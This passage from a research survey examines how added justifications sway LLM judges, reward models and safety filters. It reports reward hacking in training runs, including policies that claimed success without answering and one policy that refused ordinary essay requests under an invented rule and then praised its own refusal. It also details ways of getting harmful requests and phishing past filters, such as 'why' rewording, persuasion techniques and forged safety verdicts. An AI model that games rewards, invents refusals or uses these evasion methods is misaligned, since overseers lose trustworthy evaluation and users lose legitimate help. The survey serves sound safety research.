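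Signal detection analysis suggests that Claude agreed with the truth more often because it became stricter, not because it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its d', which measures that ability, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6, while its c, which measures strictness, rose from −0.4 to +0.6. DeepSeek-V3.1's agreement improved in the same way, with a slightly lower d' and a stricter cut-off. Since 77% of the answers were wrong, a judge could agree with the truth more often just by rejecting more. Claude found errors it had missed before, but it also rejected about 40 more of the 116 right answers.

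The larger model's reasoning misled the judges far more. When shown DeepSeek-V3.1's traces, even Claude accepted 63% of wrong answers, and its d' fell from about 2.6 to 0.4. Unlike the average JUPE judge, these judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's wrong answers came with plausible, well-structured reasoning. Part of the difference from JUPE may be that its judges also had an image to check, while these judges had only what they had learned in training.

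In mathematics, where a judge can check each step, seeing the reasoning made most judges more accurate on a set of easy problems but made five of the six less accurate on harder ones. About 95% of the answers to the easy problems were right, so a judge could have scored well by accepting every answer. The harder set had 140 problems, half of them with wrong answers. On that set, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 95.7% to 90.0% and Qwen3-14B's from 80.0% to 56.4%.

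Tu and colleagues then tested what the judges were responding to by putting four true but irrelevant facts at the start of each trace. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's share fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers were right. Putting the facts at the end of the trace had less effect on most judges. Making the facts false usually lowered acceptance further, but not consistently. GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of answers when one fact was false and 23.4% when all four were false.

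A judge can thus reject a right answer because the argument for it is badly written, or accept a wrong one because the argument is fluent. Tu and colleagues point out that flawed reasoning is no ground for rejecting an answer if the task is only to decide whether the answer is correct. None of their judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and newer models that do so may handle long traces better.

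### Reward models

All the judges in these experiments gave their verdicts in words. Researchers seem to have rarely added an explanation or self-praise to a fixed response and scored the result with a reward model. They have more often varied how confident a response sounds, which is close to claiming, without explanation, that the answer is correct.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a confidence rating to the end of responses from RewardBench, a collection of paired responses in which one is known to be better. Reward models scored each response twice, once with a high rating (7 to 10) and once with a low one (0 to 3). They consistently gave a response a higher score when it had the high rating, whether it was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse response had the high rating and the better one the low rating, the models scored the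 worse response above the better one much more often than when neither had a rating.

Newer reward models show the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They added an opening phrase expressing doubt to answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A good reward model should score right answers above wrong ones regardless of phrasing, and should score a wrong answer higher when it expresses doubt. All five instead scored wrong answers higher when stated directly. Adding doubt to the right answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

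Both results could reflect a penalty for doubt rather than a reward for confidence, because Leng and colleagues compared high confidence with low, and Fein and colleagues compared doubt with plain wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) separated these explanations by scoring plain, confident and doubtful statements with a reward model. Plain statements averaged 4.03 points, statements with a phrase of certainty 0.82, and statements with a phrase of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3.2 points means that the model would prefer the plain statement to the confident one about 96% of the time.

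If other reward models behave the same way, a policy would gain more by leaving out its doubts than by adding assurances. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising long answers could further encourage this, because hedges add length, but does not test the idea directly. The bias may come from human raters. In the data that *Relying on the Unreliable* examined, annotators tended to reject text that expressed doubt but showed no preference for expressions of certainty.

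## Experiments on safety filters and refusals

Changing a verdict to "safe" may be correct if the added words make the request milder, as one addition did when Li and colleagues compared eight safety judges. The change can still look like a mistake because researchers usually test safety filters on requests that people have already labelled harmful.

### Excuses added to harmful requests

The comparison covered Jev, five LLM judges and two small classifiers from Meta: Llama Guard 3, which labels content as safe or unsafe, and Prompt Guard 2, which checks for hidden instructions and attempts to override a model's rules. Each condition had 100 cases, and every judge was given the same cases with the same added text. Only Jev and the five LLM judges took part in the request-filtering task, because it required answers to several questions and the small classifiers output only a single label.

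The harmful requests and the 100 harmless ones used for comparison came from JailbreakBench, a public test set. With nothing added, the six judges stopped 79% to 89% of the harmful requests, either by blocking them or by sending them to a human reviewer. The judges differed more on the harmless requests, of which Jev stopped 27%, the two GPT judges 15% and 17%, and the three GLM judges 9% to 12%.

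The researchers then added three kinds of self-justification to the harmful requests: a professional credential, a fictional setting and an assurance that the purpose was educational. With each of these, every judge let through at most 6% of the requests it had previously blocked. GPT-6 Astra let 6% through when the requester claimed to be a researcher. Li and colleagues call this effect small but real because its 95% confidence interval (1% to 13%) excludes zero. But GPT-6 Astra also changed 7.5% of its decisions when it saw identical requests again, so zero is too low a baseline. The 7.5% counts changes in either direction and is not strictly comparable to the 6%, but the result is still weak evidence that the credential had an effect.

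Flat denials of harm did little better, getting at most 9% past any judge. All of these were single messages, whereas the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign both told a false story and split up the work.

An attacker can also keep rewording a request until it passes. For each judge, the researchers took the 50 blocked requests closest to the threshold and had a program add phrases one at a time, with up to eight attempts per request. The program got 11 requests past GPT-6 Astra and 5 past Jev, and the search against Jev cost about five cents. Luck may explain some of the 11. If a judge passes a borderline request by chance 3% of the time, it would pass about 22% of such requests, or 11 in 50, at least once in eight attempts.

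### Asking why instead of how

The most effective addition kept the harmful request word for word but narrowed the question to a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing, for use on a teaching slide. With this addition, 56% of the requests that GPT-6 Astra had stopped got past it. The table shows the share of stopped requests that got through when Li and colleagues used the teaching purpose and the narrower question separately and together.

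| Judge | Teaching purpose only | Narrower question only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 57% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 55% | 26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 32% | 15% |
| Jev | 0% | 0% | 9% |

For the LLM judges, the narrower question produced the whole effect. The version with only the purpose also included a demand for full detail, which may have made it look worse than a purpose alone would. However, the earlier self-justifications contained no such demand and also had almost no effect.

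Adding the teaching purpose to the narrower question roughly halved the number of requests that got past the GLM judges. Li and colleagues suggest that describing something as safety training marks the topic as dangerous.

Jev let requests through only when the message included both parts. It gave all seven of these requests a low confidence score, so a developer who sends uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer would catch them. But the narrower question alone lowered Jev's average severity rating from 2.53 to 2.23, only slightly above 2, which is enough to turn a review into a block.

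Many of the LLM judges' passes may have been correct. They were asked, among other things, how much harm could result if the chatbot complied with the message. Answering a question about why people commit a crime means describing motives, which does little harm. The LLM judges seem to have rated the answer that the message asked for, while Jev rated the harmful request quoted inside it. Which was right depends on whether the chatbot would give only the reasons or also the method, and the researchers did not record what a chatbot wrote.

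Two other additions that asked for vague answers, one for an outline without specifics and the other for an abstract discussion, got at most 8% of requests past the LLM judges. Li and colleagues think the word "why" may have made the difference, but they did not test a version that asked for a general account of how.

Asking for an explanation instead of usable content can also make chatbots less likely to refuse. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 requests that a model refused on some tries and answered on others. All of them asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan rewrote each one as a request for an explanation of the same topic and sent the new version four times. The models answered 263 of the 265 every time. Jordan would have expected about 29 if rewriting made no difference.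 The test left out the most harmful requests. It also didn't include reworded requests that still asked for usable content, so the new wording alone may explain part of the effect.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated responses to questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Answers that gave general information without usable detail drew less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals. But the six reward models in the study, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, often ranked these answers lowest, so training a model on those scores would discourage it from giving them.

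For harmless-looking questions, most of these reward models favoured full or general answers when the user gave a good motive and refusals when the user gave a bad one. The shift towards refusals is easier to defend, since few people would falsely claim a bad motive.

### Phishing emails described as training examples

Li and colleagues also had the judges look for phishing emails, which try to trick readers into giving away things like passwords or money. With nothing added, the GLM judges caught 77% to 81% of 100 phishing emails, Jev and the GPT judges caught 61% to 64%, and Llama Guard 3 caught 52%. False alarms were rare except from Llama Guard 3, which flagged 10% of legitimate emails.

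The researchers then added a sentence claiming that the email was a training example, not a real attack. Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the phishing emails it had caught before and now caught only about 20 of the 100. Its answers never changed when it was given identical emails again, so random variation can't explain the drop. The LLM judges missed 0% to 28% of the emails they had caught before, and Jev missed none.

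The same kind of sentence had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2, which was tested on a different task, finding instructions hidden in the output of software tools. The added sentence raised its detection rate from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues think that a model trained to find such instructions treats any comment about the input as a sign of an attack. If so, it would also flag harmless text that contained the comment, and the higher detection rate would not make it a better detector.

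Phishing may be harder to judge because no single cue is decisive. A judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together, and a false assurance can change the verdict. The results for forged records of an earlier safety check fit this explanation. These forgeries got no harmful requests past Jev, but they got through up to 29% of the phishing emails it had caught, and up to 33% of those GPT-6 Astra had caught. Forgeries that stated a verdict on the email got many more past Jev (10% to 24% when used alone) than those that only claimed some authority had approved it (3% to 5%). Phishing was the only task of its kind in the study, and all the emails came from one collection.

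### Harmless text around harmful responses

Other filters check what a chatbot has written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) gave four such filters 50 harmful and 50 safe responses that people had labelled. They then added text that left the harmful content in place. The table shows the percentage of the 50 harmful responses that each filter missed, so each response counts for two percentage points.

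| Filter | Nothing added | Claim that the response is safe | Harmless text after it | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 50% | 28% | 90% |

The claim of safety, which came with instructions to the judge, had almost no effect on these four filters. The harmless text, which read like a chatbot politely declining to help and explaining why safety matters, made no claim about the response. Yet it caused WildGuard, initially the most accurate of the four, to classify all 100 responses as safe. WildGuard may have treated the whole response as a refusal, even though it still contained the harmful answer.

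Length may also matter, since the experiment had no neutral text of the same length for comparison. When the researchers extended the harmless text to at least 8,000 characters, the HarmBench classifier missed 94% of harmful responses. Li and colleagues padded harmful requests with up to 16,000 tokens of ordinary text, and at most 5% got past any of their six judges. Those judges were newer and the padding did not resemble a refusal, so it isn't clear which difference explains the lower miss rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test lacked requests close to the blocking threshold, where padding should have the most effect.

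Even a change of style made some filters miss more harmful responses. Eiras and colleagues had a language model retell the responses as stories, and people who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels every time. But the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%.

The researchers also tested the claim of safety on Selene Mini, a small general-purpose judge. The share of harmful responses it labelled safe rose from 6% to 90%, and the share of safe responses it labelled harmful rose from 16% to 90%. The researchers conclude that judges built for safety are less easily swayed by such claims. But a judge swayed by the claim would have labelled nearly every response safe. Selene Mini reversed most of its verdicts, which looks more like it mixed up the two labels.

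### When honest users vouch for themselves

A reassurance can also make a judge more likely to stop a harmless request. Li and colleagues added a sentence to harmless requests. It admitted that the wording might sound alarming and that harmful requests had used similar wording, but promised that this request was legitimate. The GLM judges stopped 9% to 12% of the requests without the sentence and 19% to 31% with it. The changes for Jev and the GPT judges were within their noise. The GLM judges may have reacted to the mention of harmful requests rather than to the promise.

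In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real use. They analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students indicated that they were authorised, for example by saying they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others.

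Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would raise the refusal rate even if the claim itself had no effect. To check, the researchers removed the claim from refused requests and tried again. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the claim itself caused some refusals, although a few refused requests would probably have succeeded on a second try anyway.

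When requests contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", the models refused 50.0% of those that also claimed authorisation and 28.7% of those that did not. The 50.0% is the study's most striking figure, but it has the weakest support because the published percentages imply that it is based on only about ten requests.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attackers who make them falsely. The competition data can't show whether this distrust is justified, because all the requests came from defenders.

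Context from a developer can affect refusals much more than a user's claim does. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 36 questions about protein design to five models under four system prompts. The refusal rates of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro varied by 27 to 87 percentage points depending on the prompt, while those of two Claude models varied by at most 7 points. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's service, not the models, produces most of the Claude models' refusals, because 99.8% of them had the same safety-policy reason. If so, the small variation would be weak evidence of how the Claude models weigh context.

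### Persuading chatbots to drop a refusal

Experiments on chatbots have mostly used general persuasion techniques, only some of which involve giving a reason. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng et al., 2024), an influential early study, listed techniques from social science and used them to generate persuasive versions of harmful requests. These versions succeeded more than 92% of the time against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the more advanced models were more susceptible.

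The 92% rate counts a success in any of ten trials. If the trials were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 22% chance per trial would be enough to reach it. The method also rewrote the whole request, so some versions may have worked because the new request was milder.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, by pairing each persuasive message with a control message of similar length and tone. Across 28,000 conversations, GPT-4o-mini complied with 33.3% of the control requests and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. According to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025), compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% when users asked for an insult, and from 38.5% to 76.5% when they asked how to make a restricted drug.

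The team now calls that study preliminary. The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The team asked about six regulated substances and ran 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
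|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the model has already answered a milder request) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (other people do the same) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority (an expert is asking) | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise for the model) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (the user has done the model a favour) | 24% | 31% |

Commitment had the largest effect, but it least resembles an appended justification because it depends on what the model has already done. Excluding commitment, the average rise is about 12 points. Control rates ranged from 19% to 57% for the same six substances, so the setting shared by both messages in a pair often mattered more than the persuasion. In the 2025 study, control rates for the same insult ranged from 2% to 90%. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as a ranking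 of the principles.

Compliance rose by 16 points, compared with 39 in the earlier study. The researchers attribute the difference to the earlier study's model, which was smaller and did not reason before answering, and to its insult request, which was easier. The insult request can't explain much of the difference, since compliance with the earlier study's drug request rose by 38 points. In their written reasoning, the newer models sometimes identified flattery as an attempt at persuasion. The team chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, so these rates don't apply to requests that models always refuse.

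In August 2026, Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique on nine models, including some newer and larger ones. In this technique, someone makes a large request, expects a refusal and then asks for less. The smaller request was for a critical opinion about a type of institution, such as which type deserved a particular accusation. Claude Opus 5 answered it 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger request. Three other Claude models also answered more often after refusing. The rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

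Asking an innocent factual question first made all nine models less willing to give the opinion, by an average of 17.8 points. If Jordan had compared the technique only with conversations that began this way, the technique would have looked much more effective than it was, and the conclusion would have changed for five of the nine models.

The technique also failed on requests that the models sometimes refuse in publicly available safety tests. Most of these requests ask for usable content. None of the six models tested on them answered significantly more often than when asked directly, and Claude Opus 5 answered 13.3 percentage points less often.

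## Training runs in which models learned to claim success

In the experiments described so far, people wrote the justifications or asked a model to write them, but in some training runs policies have come up with them by themselves. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case that another team had reported. In that team's rubric-based training, policies began to praise their own advice as highly relevant, and the judge often took the praise as proof of relevance. Later studies have measured how far such habits spread and how they affect the answers.

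### How rubric-based training turns verdicts into rewards

Rubric-based reinforcement learning repeats a cycle hundreds of times. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight. For each response, an LLM judge answers yes or no to every criterion in that prompt's rubric. A program combines these answers into a single reward per response, and the training algorithm makes the policy more likely to write responses like those that scored above the group's average.

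The reward is the share of the available weight that the response earns:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all positive weights

Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults, such as leaving out a warning about serious symptoms. A fault lowers the score's numerator but not the denominator, so a poor response can score below zero.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes three criteria from a rubric for answers about how the pH of water depends on temperature. A response earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7. It earns 9 for mentioning that water absorbs heat when its molecules split into ions, and 4 for noting that people should report the temperature along with a pH value.

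| Response | Reward from a credulous judge | Reward from a judge that demands evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the first two points and omits the third | 19/23 = 0.83 | 19/23 = 0.83 |
| Only announces that it covers everything | 23/23 = 1.0 | 0/23 = 0 |

The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

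Suppose seven of the eight responses explain the first two points and one only makes the announcement. With the credulous judge, the group mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.058. The announcement gets an advantage of +2.65 and each real answer gets −0.38, so training makes the announcement more likely and the real answers less likely. With the demanding judge, the advantages are the same size but have opposite signs.

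Dividing by the standard deviation can also give a small bias a large effect. If the announcement had scored only 0.84 against 0.83 for the others, its advantage would still have been +2.65. The algorithm also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a claim of completeness at the end of a good answer becomes more likely along with the rest of the answer, even if the judge gave the claim no credit.

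Once all eight responses contain the announcement and score 1.0, every advantage is zero. The rubric then provides no training signal to move the policy back to answering the question.

### A run in which three quarters of responses claimed success

Wang, Shi and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a small model for rubric-based training. The students were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and both methods used a 32-billion-parameter teacher that could see the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learned to reproduce complete answers written by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers without seeing the rubric and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. After either kind of preparation, the student went through rubric-based training with another model, Qwen3-32B, as the judge.

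The two runs diverged on RubricHub Science, a collection of scientific and technical questions. The researchers searched the responses for phrases that mentioned the rubric, claimed correctness or described the answer's structure and length. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses under stricter instructions. The table shows the results after 600 steps of rubric-based training.

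| | Fine-tuning warm start | Distillation warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Mean score from the original grading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Mean score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model from the fine-tuning run described a derivation without giving one and declared that its answer met the rubric. It also said the answer was at least 7,000 words long, although the study's evaluation capped responses for this dataset at 2,048 tokens, far short of that length. The judge gave the answer full marks. The model from the distillation run wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

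The judge also gave full marks to all eight responses for 41.2% of the prompts in the fine-tuning run. For those prompts, the rubric scores could no longer influence the policy's training, although other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for excessive length, still could.

### What the regrading can and can't establish

The stricter instructions told the judge to give no credit for a bare claim of correctness or compliance. The judge also had to quote the part of the response that met each criterion about content. The researchers then removed credit for a criterion if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without providing one.

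Most of the fall came from the judge's own second verdict, which lowered the mean from 0.830 to 0.422. Checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. The judge could therefore recognise most of the empty claims when its instructions drew attention to them. The instructions used in training had required only a true or false for each criterion, with no explanation. The new instructions worked far better than the one-sentence warnings in JUPE, perhaps because a missing derivation is easier to notice than an error in a plausible explanation.

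Only flagged responses were regraded, and the rest kept their original scores. The 3,082 flagged responses in the fine-tuning run therefore lost an average of 0.57 points each. In the distillation run, only 1.7% of responses were flagged, so the average score could not have fallen by more than 0.017 points whatever the judge decided. The small drop in that run therefore adds little to the evidence from the flag rate. The regrading also can't show how many points an honest answer would lose under the stricter instructions, or whether the policy had found another trick that the phrase search missed.

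In a separate comparison that avoids this problem, GPT-4o-mini graded every response to 500 held-out questions, and its instructions also required quotations. The distillation run still scored higher on RubricHub Science, but only by 0.735 to 0.682 for the 3-billion-parameter student and 0.829 to 0.815 for the larger one. It isn't clear why the gap is so much smaller than in the regrading, because the questions and the judge were different and the models may have come from different points in training. The comparison supports the claim that distillation gave better results, but it doesn't show the collapse in quality that the regrading suggests.

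### Where the habit may have begun

Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the policy first learned to claim success from its teacher. For the fine-tuning run, they had shown the teacher the rubric and told it to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric or the scoring. Its answers may still have included assurances that they covered what the question required. These would have done little harm alongside a real answer, but the student could have learned to produce them, and reinforcement learning could then have favoured them over the content. In the distillation run, the student never had to reproduce a whole answer by the teacher.

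This explanation is plausible because training amplifies what a policy already writes, but the researchers did not test it by removing assurances from the teacher's answers and repeating the run.

In another run, the teacher was asked for a complete answer but not told to maximise its score. The policy learned a different shortcut. When a question called for an explanation, it wrote an outline telling the reader what to explain. One such outline, for a question about solid-state drives, earned all 30 available points. After 896 steps, 42.6% of responses were flagged by a rule that looked for five or more bullet points of this kind, though the rule can also flag legitimate advice, such as the steps of a procedure. Regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. The change suggests that the teacher's text influences which shortcut the policy learns, and that the policy is likely to learn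 some shortcut because the judge is easily fooled.

The study covers only small models and health and science questions, and a single model supplied all the training rewards. The researchers acknowledge that a judge better at spotting unsupported claims could change which behaviours training reinforces, and so change the advantage of distillation.

### A judge with a built-in weakness for self-praise

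An ordinary judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a judge with a known bias. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against the rubric. Another copy looked for self-praise, and a response that contained any received a bonus:

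training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the response praises itself, otherwise 0)

The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see whether an increase came from better answers or from the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, once on instruction-following tasks and once on health questions.

The policy began to collect the bonus at about step 478 on the instruction-following tasks and step 460 on the health questions. Its training reward kept rising while its rubric score levelled off or fell. A team that stopped at step 400 would have missed the problem, because little seemed wrong up to that point.

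Qwen3-4B produced self-praise in 95% of 300 trials when the researchers asked for it directly, so difficulty in writing it did not cause the delay. They found a likelier reason: self-praise tended to accompany failure in the first 60 steps. The odds that a response praised itself were about half as high among successful responses as among unsuccessful ones, so a policy that was mainly learning to do the task would at first have moved away from self-praise. By contrast, when the bonus rewarded particular words that were about as common in good responses as in bad ones, the policy began to exploit the bonus by about step 116 on one dataset and 91 on the other.

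The models trained with the bonus scored worse than the original model on two tests. On a separate test of instruction following, the original scored 31.7, a version trained without the bonus scored 33.3 and the version trained with it scored 23.7. On health questions, the scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1, in the same order. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, the model that had learned self-praise on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the version trained without the bonus. The researchers suggest that the judge on that benchmark may have some of the same preferences.

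The experiment shows how much damage a bias of this size can do. That is hard to measure in a run like the one on RubricHub Science, where nobody has a reward free of the judge's bias. The experiment can't show how many real judges have the bias, because the researchers added it themselves.

### Rubrics that mostly reward the presence of something

A policy can also raise its score without fooling the judge if the rubric gives credit for things that are easy to add. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, chosen as a weak judge, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the training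 judges' verdicts.

To measure how often the policy was fooling the judge, the researchers looked at criteria for which a response had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% during the medical run and from 63% to 75% during the science run. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced a similar rise, so the policy's small size alone doesn't explain the problem.

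The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole (36%), treated something unstated as if the response had said it (35%), or accepted a related point in place of the exact one (29%). In a preliminary test by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, which Wang, Shi and colleagues also used for their held-out comparison, gave credit against the panel's majority verdict on 19.8% of science criteria. It had not been instructed to look for shortcuts.

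Mahmoud and colleagues then had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. The table shows this breakdown and the share of criteria that responses met before and after training on medical questions with the strong judge.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
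|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety advice | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Factual correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Scores for safety advice improved the most. A typical criterion requires the response to tell the reader to consult a healthcare provider before acting. The policy can satisfy it in almost any medical answer by adding one standard sentence, without changing anything else. Although these criteria carried only 8.4% of the weight, they account for about a fifth of the total rise in the score.

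Such advice is often worth including, and the figures don't separate the cases where it helped from those where it was boilerplate. But when the panel rated the responses for safety without seeing the rubric, the average rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61 out of 7. If the added advice had mostly been useful, the rating should have risen.

The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model's answers, which had nearly tripled in length, as more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

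The instructions for judging without the rubric may have exaggerated this reversal, because they required the panel to score a response with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which favours the original model. The link between presence-based criteria and longer answers is also only a correlation, and the researchers trained each configuration once. The same pattern was weaker on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians. Presence-based criteria make up 76.1% of the weight there, and the overall rating fell by 0.24 points after training, compared with 1.02 on the RubricHub questions.

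An unsupported claim of success exploits both problems. A rubric that checks whether something is present encourages the policy to claim that it is, and a judge that treats unstated content as stated gives credit for the claim. In response, some developers have added criteria that penalise self-praise.

### Why fixed tests can miss what training finds

Training can expose a judge to justifications that the designers of a fixed test didn't think of, because the judge scores whatever the policy writes. In the RubricHub Science run, the policy wrote 4,096 responses per step, or about 2.5 million by step 600, and found the judge's weakness without an attacker's help.

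Good results on a fixed test may therefore reveal little about how well a judge will work in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the standard of quality. They measured how closely each small judge agreed with it on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its score directly reached 87.8, close to the 85.9 reached by a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first.

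The judges produced very different policies. Those trained with the larger judge learned to score highly with it but scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b. Those trained with the reasoning judge scored highly with both, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that one policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, refused ordinary requests such as writing a short essay. It invented a rule that forbade the request, then added an assessment praising its own refusal as correct and well explained. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses, and all of them used this strategy. The scores rose late, as self-praise did in the controlled experiment, and climbed quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

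The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The strategy was less effective on the benchmark's harder prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%. The responses also contained text meant to make the answer appear to have ended, which is a form of prompt injection. The researchers did not test the parts separately, so the self-assessment may explain only some of the effect.

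The researchers added rules aimed at this exact pattern to the judge's instructions, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. By contrast, Qwen3-32B had caught most of the empty claims on RubricHub Science once its instructions mentioned them. One possible reason is that a refusal is sometimes the right response, so a judge can find it plausible, whereas a missing derivation is an unambiguous fault.

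*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B checked a policy's responses against reference solutions. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the policy had learned to write only a generic phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. The judge kept marking these phrases as correct, even though they contained no claim at all.

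The team then tested other judges with a fixed set of similar phrases and single punctuation marks in place of answers. On questions from many subjects, the most effective of these inputs fooled Qwen2.5-72B in 70.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 28.9% and Claude 4 in 4.1%.

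## Trials of defences

Most trials of defences have measured reward hacking in general. The few that have dealt with self-praise report their results in less detail.

### Criteria that penalise self-praise

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. A response earned a reward of 1 if the judge found that it met every criterion in its rubric, and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the model's responses began to include self-praise, claiming that all the instructions had been followed, and this earned undeserved rewards. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One required the response to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other required it to be complete, without a cut-off last sentence.

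In one example, a teacher asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, with about half of them mentioning fruit or vegetables. A policy trained without the two criteria followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, vouched for the whole set and then repeated the jokes several times. A policy trained with the criteria wrote five jokes and stopped, but it still didn't follow the instructions fully, because all five mentioned fruit or vegetables.

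He and colleagues say that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with sample responses and don't report how often the policy praised itself with and without the criteria. Their training as a whole raised the share of test responses that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%, but another language model judged that test, and self-praise might sway it too. Scores on IFEval, which programs grade, rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%, though there was little room for improvement.

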